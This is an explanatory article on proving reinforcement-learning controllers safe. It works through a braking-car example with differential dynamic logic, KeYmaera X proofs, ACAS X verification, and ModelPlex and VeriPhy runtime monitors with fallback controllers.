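# Provably correct reinforcement learning: the separate formal methods and how they might be combined

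## What it means to prove a learned controller correct

Reinforcement learning programs use trial and error to find a rule for choosing actions. In a robot, car or aircraft, this rule can serve as the controller, which turns measurements into commands for motors and brakes. Provably correct reinforcement learning aims to prove mathematically that such a controller is correct, which usually means that the machine never enters a dangerous state. It draws on formal methods, a branch of computer science in which engineers write requirements in a precise logical language and check by computer that a system meets them. Several logic-based techniques supply parts of such a proof, but Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* calls them "fragmented solutions".

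### A car approaching a stop line

A braking car illustrates most of the difficulty of proving a learned controller correct. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) uses a car near a stop sign as its teaching example. In a version with numbers, the car travels at 20 m/s and must stop before a point 62 m ahead. Its maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and its maximum braking is 4 m/s². The controller chooses an acceleration at least every 0.5 s, and that choice stays in force until the next decision. Between decisions, the car obeys the differential equations x′ = v and v′ = a, where x is its position, v its speed, a its acceleration, and the prime marks a rate of change over time. The car never rolls backward.

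Full braking from 20 m/s takes 20² / (2 · 4) = 50 m, so a controller that braked fully at once would stop the car safely, but 12 m short of the line. The problem is to determine, for every position and speed, which accelerations the controller can choose for the next half second and still be able to stop the car in time.

### Learning from reward

In the vocabulary that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the learning program is an agent and everything outside it is the environment. Control engineers call the same two things the controller and the plant. At each step the agent receives the state s, here the car's position and speed, and picks an action, here an acceleration. The environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number by which the designer marks the step as good or bad. The rule that assigns actions to states is the policy, written π. Today it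 is usually a neural network, a function with a large set of adjustable numbers inside it. A policy has a value in each state,

V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

which is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training adjusts the numbers in the network so as to raise this expectation.

Many algorithms train two functions side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic is an estimate of V_π, and after each step the algorithm computes how far that estimate was off:

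δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A positive δ means the step went better than the critic had predicted, and the algorithm then makes the chosen action more likely in that state. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this loop as the basis of many algorithms that use neural networks. The loop needs a great many steps, and crashes during the early ones would be expensive on a real car, so engineers usually run it in a simulator.

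This procedure does not rule out crashes after training. Suppose the designer of the braking car gives a reward of −1 for every half second until the car halts near the line, and −1,000 for passing it. A cautious policy takes 14 steps and never passes the line, so its value is −14, ignoring the discount. A bolder policy takes 13 steps but passes the line once in 2,000 approaches, so its value is −13 − 1,000/2,000 = −13.5. Because this is higher, a perfectly successful training run would end with the bolder policy. A larger penalty would lower the crash rate at which the bolder policy is preferred, but for any finite penalty, some nonzero crash rate is low enough to give the bolder policy the higher value.

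### What test runs can show

Testing the finished controller can find faults, but it cannot show that there are none, because the car's position and speed vary continuously and any number of runs visits only a sample of the states. If a controller completes n independent runs without failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 approaches to the line without failure, the rate could still be about one in 10,000. Even this bound holds only for speeds, roads and brakes like those in the test.

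For road traffic, the amount of testing required is impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Fulton and colleagues add that, under a purely statistical approach, even a slight change to the system means collecting all the evidence again. This may be the more serious objection for a network that is retrained often.

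A controller can also pass its tests and still have widespread faults. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network for 1.4 million steps to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The network completed a 30,000-step test without a crash, but a mathematical analysis then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The unsafe behaviour appears only under particular sequences of turbulence, which the simulator rarely produced because it drew turbulence uniformly at random. The finding does not imply that a crash is likely in ordinary wind, but the test gave no evidence about how the network handles those sequences. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, likewise found crashes in two highway-driving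 networks that had performed flawlessly in simulation.

Prebet and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning typically fails to teach an agent about worst cases that are unlikely to occur in training. Testing in the same simulator rarely produces those cases either.

### The network and its physical surroundings

A proof can cover all states at once, but it must cover the network together with the brakes, the road and the timing of decisions, because safety depends on all of them. Mitsch also starts from this point. Suppose a network orders full braking whenever the car is 55 m or less from the line. With brakes of 4 m/s², a car that reaches the 55 m mark at 20 m/s needs 50 m and stops in time, provided the next decision comes soon enough. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the same car with the same network needs about 67 m and passes the line.

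Verification, which means proving that an existing system satisfies a specification, therefore comes in two forms. Open-loop verification examines the network alone. A typical result is that the network outputs full braking for every distance below 55 m and every speed between 0 and 20 m/s. Open-loop tools can handle fairly large networks, but their results leave out the physics and so cannot by themselves justify a claim about the car. A fault they find may also be harmless, because the moving car may never produce the input that triggers it.

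Closed-loop verification analyzes the whole cycle, in which the network's output changes the car's motion and the new position and speed become the network's next input. Safety requires this analysis, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes as often even harder than open-loop verification. One common method, time-bounded reachability, follows the cycle one decision at a time. The tool starts from the set of possible starting states, computes a set that contains every state the car could be in after one decision, uses that set to compute the next, and so on. The exact sets can rarely be computed, so the tool uses larger sets that contain them. The excess tends to accumulate until the computed set overlaps the forbidden region, even though the real car would never go there, and the tool can then no longer determine whether the controller is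 safe.

### Seconds or unlimited time

The accumulated excess explains why closed-loop guarantees usually have a time limit. Mitsch puts the practical limit at seconds, too short to conclude much about a flight of several hours. Teuber and colleagues tried four closed-loop tools on a network for following another car. Only one gave a guarantee, after about twelve minutes of computing. It covered 0.009% of the states of interest for 0.1 seconds, far less than the length of a car journey. They were comparing the tools with their own method, and such results depend heavily on the example.

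A guarantee that covers only a limited time can also hold for an unsafe controller. For example, if a controller always accelerates at 2 m/s², the car has travelled 44 m after two seconds and has not passed the line, so a two-second guarantee holds. But the car is then moving at 24 m/s with 18 m left, and it would need 72 m to stop. A collision is already certain, but it happens after the two seconds that the analysis covers.

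Guarantees for unlimited time need a different kind of argument, usually induction. This requires finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. If the invariant also excludes the forbidden states, the car stays safe after any number of cycles, and there is no need to trace its motion step by step.

### Safety and liveness

Staying behind the line is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Getting to the line is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains the logical notation engineers use to write such requirements, with operators for "always" and "eventually". If x starts at 0, the car's safety requirement is "always x ≤ 62", and its liveness requirement might be "eventually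 v = 0 and x ≥ 60".

A finite recording can show a breach of safety, because there is a first moment at which the car is over the line, but it cannot show a breach of liveness while the car might still arrive. A safety proof can rest on an invariant. According to Mitsch, a liveness proof has to supply either a finite strategy that reaches the goal or a function that measures progress towards it.

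A car that brakes to a halt after 50 m and stays there permanently satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness property. A proof of safety is therefore not evidence that a controller does its job well. Much of the appeal of combining proof with learning is that a controller can be proved to satisfy the safety property while being trained, through its reward, to improve speed, comfort and fuel use.

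### What "provably correct" covers

To say that a controller is provably correct is to say that a stated property can be proved to hold for every starting state that meets a stated condition and every motion that a stated model allows. This is much stronger than the result of falsification, which searches for inputs that break the requirement, because such inputs may exist even if the search finds none. But the claim is still relative to the property, condition and model that a person wrote down.

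Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind such proofs. The first is that the relevant state of the world is available in symbolic form. In the braking example, the controller is given the distance to the stop line as a number, 62, whereas a real car must use camera images to detect the line and estimate its distance. The second is that the designer knows which actions the controlled vehicle, and every other vehicle or person in the model, might take in each state. The model doesn't have to specify which action each will take, but it must include every possible one. The third is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. If the real car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the proof is still valid for the model, but its conclusion may not hold for the real car.

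Correctness in this sense is also separate from the correctness of the learning algorithm. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, that two classic algorithms converge. One is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and which after each step adds to the entry the correction

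α[r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)],

where α is a step size and b ranges over the possible next actions. Zhang's theorem states that with probability 1 the table approaches the optimal values as the number of steps grows without limit, for finitely many states and actions and under further conditions on the step sizes and on how the process moves between states.

That result describes where training would end up if it ran forever, and "optimal" there means optimal for the reward. The bolder of the two braking policies above had the higher value, so an algorithm that provably converges could converge on a policy that sometimes takes the car past the line. Someone may also stop training early, using an algorithm with no convergence theorem, and still prove the resulting network safe, because the safety proof depends on the controller and its surroundings rather than on how the controller was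 trained.

### Seven techniques

Mitsch lists seven logic-based techniques relevant to the problem. Several use a control envelope, a deliberately loose controller that allows many actions in a given state, all of them safe. A control envelope therefore describes a family of safe controllers.

| Technique | Question | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Does every action that the control envelope allows keep the modelled machine safe, for unlimited time? | Whether a particular network stays within the envelope, and whether the model fits the real machine |
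| Runtime monitoring | Do the action just proposed and the motion just measured agree with the proved model? | How often the network will need correction once it is in use |
| Component contracts | Do parts with separate proofs remain safe when they work together? | Whether a learned part keeps to its contract |
| Explanation of trained networks | What does the network do in which situations? | Whether those responses are safe |
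| Reward shaping | How can training favour the actions that the proved model allows? | Whether the finished network chooses only such actions |
| Control envelope synthesis | Under what conditions is each action safe? | What a trained network does under those conditions |
| Neural network verification | Does the network meet a given specification on all possible inputs? | Where the specification comes from, and why meeting it makes the machine safe |

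## 2008 to 2015: proving a model of the whole machine safe

Induction over control cycles needs a language that can describe the controller and the moving car together. André Platzer published such a language, differential dynamic logic (dL), in 2008. Its hybrid programs describe what a machine can do, and its formulas state what is true afterwards. A hybrid program is much like an ordinary program, but it can contain differential equations and leave choices open.

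### Hybrid programs and formulas

Seven constructs make up the program notation.

| Construct | Effect | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Gives x the value of the expression e | a := −4 applies full braking |
| x := ∗ | Gives x an arbitrary real value | a := ∗ picks any acceleration |
| ?P | Continues if P is true, and otherwise discards the run | ?v ≤ 20 keeps only runs at 20 m/s or less |
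| x′ = f(x) & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true | x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0 drives forward |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β | a := 2 ∪ a := −4 accelerates or brakes |
| α; β | Runs α, then β | First choose an acceleration, then drive |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times, including zero | A journey of any number of control cycles |

An if-statement needs no construct of its own, because "if P then α" is the same as (?P; α) ∪ ?¬P.

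A dL formula can compare arithmetic expressions and combine the comparisons with "not", "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists". It can also contain programs. The box formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every run of the program α from that state, and the diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one run. For example, [x′ = v, v′ = −4 & v ≥ 0] x < 62 is true for a car at x = 0 with a speed of 20 m/s, because the car stops after 50 m, but false at 23 m/s, because the car then needs about 66 m to stop.

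Because a differential equation can run for any length of time, "every run" includes runs that end in the middle of a control cycle, so the box covers every moment of the journey. Runs that fail a test do not count, so a box formula is true of any program that has no complete runs, and a careless modeller can produce a worthless proof this way.

### One proof for many controllers

As Prebet and colleagues note, safety theorems in dL very commonly have the same shape:

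initial condition → [(controller; motion)∗] safe

If the initial condition holds, then the machine is safe after any number of control cycles. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, give a version based on the European Train Control System, in which a train must stop before the end of its permitted stretch of track. The same model fits the braking car. Let e be the position of the stop line, A the maximum acceleration, B the maximum braking and T the longest time between decisions. The parts are then:

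controller: (?G; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)

motion: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

safe: e − x > 0

The clock t ensures that the controller runs again within T seconds. It may run sooner, so the theorem also covers a controller that reacts at irregular intervals. The inequality is strict, so the car must stop short of the line. G is the guard for accelerating, and finding it is the main difficulty.

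The controller here is a control envelope, so a proof about it covers every controller that chooses among the allowed actions, whether its designer cared about comfort, fuel or speed. A proof about one particular network would be out of date after the next round of training. Kabra and colleagues add that the envelope only has to model the parts of a controller that matter for safety, so the approach can be used for industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly. Someone must still show separately that the actual controller stays inside the envelope.

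An envelope must also allow the controller at least one action. If a state allowed none, every run from it would end at a failed test, and the box formula would be vacuously true. Kabra and colleagues therefore require at least one guard to be true in every state that satisfies the invariant. The braking model meets this requirement because braking has no guard.

### The braking proof

A proof by invariant consists of three smaller proofs: that the initial condition implies the invariant J, that one pass through the loop preserves J, and that J implies safety (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022, *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*).

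A car that brakes fully from speed v travels v²/2B before it stops. This suggests the invariant

J: e − x > v²/2B,

together with v ≥ 0 and the assumption that A, B and T are positive. In words, the car is far enough from the line that it can still stop. The theorem takes J as part of its initial condition, since no controller could save a car that started too close. J also implies safety at once, because v²/2B is never negative. All the work is in the remaining proof, that one control cycle preserves J.

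The axioms of dL reduce a claim about the whole cycle to claims about its parts. They turn [α; β]φ into [α][β]φ, and [α ∪ β]φ into [α]φ ∧ [β]φ. A test [?P]φ becomes P → φ, and an assignment [x := e]φ becomes φ with e in place of x. This leaves two claims about motion, one for each action.

Suppose the car brakes. After t seconds its speed is v − Bt and it has travelled vt − Bt²/2. The distance it still needs for stopping is

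(v − Bt)²/2B = v²/2B − (vt − Bt²/2),

so the stopping distance has shrunk by exactly the distance travelled. The slack, meaning the distance to the line minus the stopping distance, stays the same. In the example the car starts 62 m from the line at 20 m/s and needs 50 m, which leaves 12 m of slack. After one second of braking it has travelled 18 m and slowed to 16 m/s. It now has 44 m left and needs 32 m, and the slack is still 12 m.

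Suppose instead that the car accelerates. After t seconds it has travelled vt + At²/2 and its speed is v + At, so J still holds if

e − x > vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B.

This has to be true for every t from 0 to T, because the cycle may end at any of those times. The right-hand side grows with t, so it is enough to check t = T. The guard is therefore

G: e − x > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

G accounts for the distance covered in one cycle at full acceleration plus the distance needed to stop afterwards. It is also exact, because if G is false and the car accelerates for the full T seconds, even full braking afterwards will not stop the car short of the line.

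With the example's numbers, the guard requires more than 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 = 65.375 m. The car has 62 m, so it may not accelerate at 2 m/s². Holding its speed for one cycle and then braking would be safe, since that takes 10 + 50 = 60 m, but the two-action envelope does not include that option. An engineer can add it as a third branch, (?e − x > vT + v²/2B; a := 0), and the proof still holds. The car may then hold its speed for half a second, after which it is 52 m from the line and must brake. It stops 2 m short of the line, compared with 12 m if it had braked immediately. A more permissive envelope would allow any acceleration a between 0 and A that passes the same test with a in place of A. From 62 m at 20 m/s, the car could then accelerate at up to about 0.75 m/s².

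### Invariants without solutions

The calculation above used the solution of the differential equation, which is easy to find when acceleration is constant. For most realistic motion, the solution is complicated or has no closed form. A dL proof can often use the rate of change of the invariant instead.

Write the slack as m = e − x − v²/2B. Its rate of change is m′ = −x′ − v·v′/B. The differential equation for braking gives x′ = v and v′ = −B, and substituting these yields

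m′ = −v + v = 0.

The slack is constant, so if it starts positive, it stays positive. In general, a quantity m stays positive if it starts positive and m′ ≥ 0 throughout the motion. The condition m > 0 is then a differential invariant, and checking it takes only differentiation and algebra.

The benefit is clearer when air resistance also slows the car, so that v′ = −B − kv² for some k ≥ 0. The solution now involves tangents and logarithms, but the same substitution gives m′ = kv³/B, which is never negative when the car moves forward, so the invariant still holds. The check correctly fails for acceleration, where m′ = −v(1 + A/B) and the example car loses 1.5 m of slack for every metre it travels. Half a second at full acceleration covers 10.25 m and uses up 15.375 m of slack, more than the 12 m available.

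### Choices that belong to two players

A dL formula treats all open choices alike. The box covers every combination of the controller's choices and the timing of the cycles. This works for checking whether an envelope is safe, but not for asking whether a controller could stay safe by choosing well, whatever the timing, which requires a "there exists" for the controller's choices and a "for all" for the timing.

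Platzer's differential game logic, or dGL, published in full in 2015, assigns the choices in a program to two players called Angel and Demon. Angel makes every choice by default, but the added operator αᵈ swaps the players' roles in α, and α ∩ β is shorthand for a choice that Demon makes. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy for reaching φ however Demon plays, and the box formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy for reaching φ however Angel plays. In programs without the swap, the formulas mean the same as in dL.

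Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with the formula [(v := 1 ∩ v := −1); {x′ = v}] x ≠ 0. Demon picks a direction, and Angel then decides how long the motion lasts. Demon moves x upwards if it is positive and downwards if it is negative, so x never reaches zero. If x is zero, Angel stops the motion immediately and wins. The formula is therefore true exactly when x ≠ 0.

For the car, the corresponding formula is [((a := A ∩ a := −B); motion)∗] e − x > 0. Demon chooses whether to accelerate or brake, while Angel chooses the number of cycles and how long each lasts, up to T seconds. Demon can win exactly when e − x > v²/2B, because always braking is its best strategy. The braking invariant is therefore the largest possible, and no controller with these two actions can guarantee safety outside it. *CESAR* uses such games to compute invariants and guards automatically.

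### KeYmaera X

Mistakes in hand-derived safety proofs can go unnoticed for a long time. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In *KeYmaera X* (2015), Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues describe rebuilding an earlier prover, KeYmaera, whose single large body of code had become hard to trust and extend. In the new design, only a small core can certify a proof step. The core had about 1,700 lines of code and 49 axioms at the time, few enough for a person to inspect. It has since grown to about 2,000 lines, according to the project page.

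Proving theorems directly from axioms is tedious, so users work with tactics, small programs that search for proofs. Fulton and colleagues give a tactic for proving that a car that can only accelerate or coast never moves backward. The tactic supplies the invariant v ≥ 0 and splits the loop into its three proofs. It then separates the two actions, solves the differential equation for each, and uses a general-purpose tactic for the remaining arithmetic. The core still checks every step, so a faulty tactic can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the core certify a false theorem.

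Removing the programs and differential equations leaves a formula about real numbers, such as an inequality that must hold for every t from 0 to T. Quantifier elimination turns it into an equivalent formula without "for all" or "exists". For positive T and v, for instance, "d > vt for every t from 0 to T" becomes d > vT. An algorithm can always do this for polynomial formulas, but in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is 256 for three variables and about 18 quintillion for six. The braking proof has seven variables (x, v, e, A, B, T and t), but its formulas are simple enough to be far from the worst case. In larger proofs, much of the skill lies in breaking the arithmetic into pieces that the algorithm can finish.

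This step also weakens the claim of a small trusted core, because KeYmaera X hands the arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica and Z3 and relies on their answers. It records each answer as a separate lemma, so a user can check it with a second program. A verified replacement for these programs was still under development in 2026.

### Half a trillion cases

The best-known proofs in dL concern ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 advisories to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It selects the advisory from a table that an optimization program computed in advance by maximizing expected value, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table resembles a learned policy and can make the same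 kind of trade-off as the bolder braking policy.

Checking the table directly is infeasible. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put its size at 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out in which geometric configurations each advisory is safe. Safe here means that the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the simplest of these theorems in the standard shape:

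(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)∗] no collision

L describes the safe region for the current advisory and serves the same purpose as the guard in the car example. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one. The region is defined with symbols where the car example used numbers, such as a symbol for the pilot's minimum vertical acceleration, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

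The proofs gave researchers a standard to compare ACAS X against, but they do not establish that ACAS X itself is safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin and colleagues reported cases in which the version they examined gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. Such a conflict does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the simplest theorem requires an advisory to remain safe forever, while the real system can issue a later advisory to correct an earlier one.

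The early theorems also assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by moving from dL to dGL, with the two aircraft as players. They proved that the pilot has a strategy for avoiding collision even if the other aircraft manoeuvres badly, as long as its acceleration stays within a known limit. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can evade an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

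### How much expert labour is left

The standard objection to such proofs is that they take too much work and too few people can do them. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, measures how much of this work a computer can do. It runs each problem in three ways: with a complete proof script, with hints such as the loop invariant, and with no help. The table shows how many problems KeYmaera X proved, as reported in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

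| Problems | With script, 2025 / 2026 | With hints, 2025 / 2026 | Automatic, 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 small hybrid systems | 60 / 60 | 52 / 49 | 50 / 50 |
| 141 differential equations without a controller | 107 / 101 | 96 / 56 | 59 / 85 |
| 8 case studies on trains, aircraft and robots | 8 / 8 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

The number of automatic proofs about pure motion rose from 59 to 85 in a year, which the 2026 report attributes to better invariant generation and the use of several arithmetic programs at once. The computer and the selection of arithmetic programs also changed, so the gain may not all come from the prover. The count in the hints column fell because the prover no longer falls back on full automation when a hint fails. The scripted and automatic results for the case studies did not change. Checking a finished script took 9 seconds on average in 2026, so the slow part is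 finding the proof.

Language models are now taking over that part as well. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write tactics for KeYmaera X. The model analyzes the problem and proposes a script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it failed, and the model summarizes the lessons from the attempt before trying again. This procedure proved all five hard case studies the researchers had prepared, within a budget of $24 each. The prover's own automation proved none of them, and the procedure proved only two without the summaries.

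One of the five, about a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days to prove. The program proved it for about $7. In another, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers for ever by releasing animals at unpredictable intervals. The winning strategy is to return both populations to the level at which neither changes. To prove that they stay there, GPT-5 had to choose a rarely used rule for differential equations, because the usual one does not apply directly. The finished script has 49 lines.

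This arrangement doesn't require anyone to trust the language model, because the proof checker rejects a wrong script. Five problems are a small sample, and the same researchers designed both the problems and the procedure. But GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and the objection about labour is much weaker than it was in 2015.

### A proof of the wrong model

In the proving experiments, the provers received the models of the machine as part of their input. A prover, with or without a language model, does not detect a danger that the machine's model leaves out.

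Selvaraj and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They modelled a car that must stop for obstacles, with a safety controller that overrides unsafe requests for acceleration. Their faulty version of this controller permits acceleration whenever the obstacle is farther away than

vT + AT²/2.

This is the guard from the braking proof with the stopping distance left out. For the example car at 20 m/s, it requires only 10.25 m of clearance, so the controller could accelerate with an obstacle 11 m ahead. KeYmaera X still proved the model safe, and the proof contains no error.

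The fault is in the description of the obstacle. At the start of each cycle, the model picks a new obstacle position and keeps only positions at which the car can still stop. The intention was reasonable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper. But if the car has just driven too close, this condition discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was. For example, suppose the car starts from rest 1 m from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 m away and would need 0.54 m to stop with braking of 3 m/s², so the model keeps only runs in which the obstacle moves out of the way.

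Selvaraj and colleagues propose to fix this error by requiring an invariant that permits only states in which the obstacle is also able to stay put. With that requirement, the proof of the faulty controller fails and the proof of a controller with the full guard succeeds. They also describe models whose assumptions are so strong that the safety controller never has to act. A simple way to detect this is to delete the controller and try the proof again, because a proof that still succeeds shows nothing about the controller.

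Both checks compare one part of the model with another, and a computer can carry them out. Neither can detect that the brakes deliver 3 m/s² on a wet road when the model assumes 4, because that requires measurements from the moving car.

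## 2016 to 2018: runtime monitors derived from the proof

The safety theorem applies to a real car only if the car's controller stays inside the envelope and its motion fits the model's equations. No one can prove this in advance, because no one has an exact description of the car. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks both conditions during the journey, using arithmetic formulas, called monitors, derived from the proved model. A program on the car evaluates the monitors in every control cycle, and the safety theorem applies to that journey as long as they are true.

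### From a dL formula to arithmetic

Suppose the car takes two consecutive readings. Let x, v, a and t stand for the values at the first reading, and x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the values at the second. The second reading fits the model if some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. In dL, this is a diamond formula:

⟨(controller; motion)∗⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The safety theorem uses a box modality because every run of the model must be safe, while the monitor uses a diamond because it needs only one run that matches the sensor measurements.

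This formula contains a loop, open choices and differential equations, so the car's computer could not evaluate it directly in half a second. ModelPlex therefore simplifies it offline by trying to prove it in KeYmaera X. The proof cannot be completed, because the formula is false for many pairs of readings, but the attempt still simplifies the formula step by step. The first step replaces the loop with a single pass, which is a stricter requirement. The axioms of dL then remove the other program constructs. The assignment a := ∗ becomes "there exists an acceleration", and the differential equation becomes "there exists a duration". The readings a⁺ and t⁺ supply these two values. Quantifier elimination removes any remaining "for all" or "exists".

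The result is plain arithmetic over old and new values, together with a proof that it implies the diamond formula. The monitor therefore never accepts a step that the model forbids, but it can reject one that the model allows, because the reverse implication may fail. Evaluating the monitor takes time proportional to its length. The controller monitors that KeYmaera X derived for a water tank, a cruise control, a robot and a speed limiter contained between 12 and 163 operators, and each took at most 24 seconds to derive.

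The correctness theorem guarantees that the latest reading is a safe state if the model has a safety proof, the first reading satisfies the initial condition, and every consecutive pair of readings passes the monitor. This holds because each passed check corresponds to a run of the model from one reading to the next, and these runs join into one long run, which the safety proof covers. The correctness theorem does not cover the moments between readings unless there is a known limit on how far the real motion can stray from the model.

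### The controller monitor for the braking car

A controller monitor checks each action the controller proposes before the command reaches the brakes or engine. For the braking car, one such envelope permits any acceleration a between −B and A that still leaves the car able to stop in time. The condition on a depends on whether the car comes to a halt within the cycle.

If v + aT ≥ 0, the car does not halt before the cycle ends, and the monitor requires

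vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B < e − x.

This is the guard from the braking proof, with the proposed acceleration a in place of A. At 20 m/s and 62 m from the line, it becomes 60 + 2.625a + a²/32 < 62, which gives the limit of about 0.75 m/s².

If v + aT < 0, the car halts early, after v²/(−2a) metres, and the monitor requires

v²/(−2a) < e − x.

The first formula would be dangerous here. Suppose the car is 4 cm from the line, moving at 0.5 m/s, and the controller proposes to brake at 2 m/s². The formula gives a required distance of about 3 cm, so the monitor would accept the proposal. But the car needs 6.25 cm to stop and crosses the line after a tenth of a second. The formula is wrong because it models the car as rolling backward after it stops, for the rest of the half second.

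ModelPlex also adds the conditions x⁺ = x, v⁺ = v and t⁺ = 0, because the model's controller changes only the acceleration and resets the clock.

### The model monitor

A model monitor checks the whole step, including the motion that followed the decision. For the braking car it adds these conditions to the limits on acceleration:

x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, v ≥ 0 and v⁺ ≥ 0.

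After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 18 m/s. On the wet road, where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car is moving at 18.5 m/s, so the monitor's check fails. The check also fails if the controller ran late, because t⁺ then exceeds T.

A controller monitor would miss both faults. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulated water tank, the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow command before it took effect. When water later flowed in faster than commanded, only the model monitor detected it.

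If a car brakes to a halt after 0.3 s and stands still for another 0.2 s, no single run of the braking equation matches this motion, because the equation cannot continue past v = 0. Prebet and colleagues solve this in their highway model with a correction step that sets a stopped car's acceleration to zero, so that time can advance.

### Switching to a fallback controller

When the controller monitor rejects an action, a fallback controller supplies a replacement. For the car, the fallback is full braking, which passes the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant e − x > v²/2B. The untrusted controller can therefore be arbitrarily complicated.

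Mitsch connects this arrangement to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In Sha's Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a simple and reliable controller stands by to take over from a more capable but less trustworthy one. The engineer must verify the reliable controller and determine when to switch. ModelPlex derives the switching condition from the safety proof and monitors the physical motion as well as the controller.

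The switch has to happen early because a car cannot undo its motion, whereas ordinary software can often stop after an error and undo the last step. Monitoring the safety condition x < e would raise the alarm only when the car had reached the line. Monitoring the invariant would also be too late. The invariant holds at 62 m and 20 m/s, but half a second of full acceleration would break it, and full braking could then no longer keep the car from crossing. The controller monitor rejects the acceleration because it calculates the state one cycle ahead.

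This calculation assumes that the car will carry out the command exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore describe a third kind of monitor, the prediction monitor, which requires the invariant to hold despite any deviation up to a stated bound during the next cycle. If the actual acceleration might exceed the command by 0.2 m/s², the prediction monitor would accept commands only up to about 0.55 m/s² in the same situation.

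### VeriPhy: from the formula to machine code

The monitor formulas use exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A rounding error, or a mistake in translating the formula into a program, could make a false comparison come out true. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that extends the guarantee to machine code.

VeriPhy wraps the untrusted controller in a program called a sandbox. In each cycle, the sandbox gets an action from the controller and evaluates the controller monitor. It sends either that action or the fallback action to the motors, then reads the sensors and evaluates the model monitor.

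The sandbox represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound on the true value. A comparison can therefore have three results. If the car needs 60 m and the interval for the remaining distance is 60.1 to 60.3 m, the distance is sufficient. If the interval is 59.7 to 59.9 m, it is insufficient, and if the interval is 59.9 to 60.1 m, the result is "unknown". The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failure, so rounding can cause an unnecessary intervention but cannot prevent a necessary one. The CakeML compiler, which has its own machine-checked correctness proof, translates the sandbox into code for ordinary processors.

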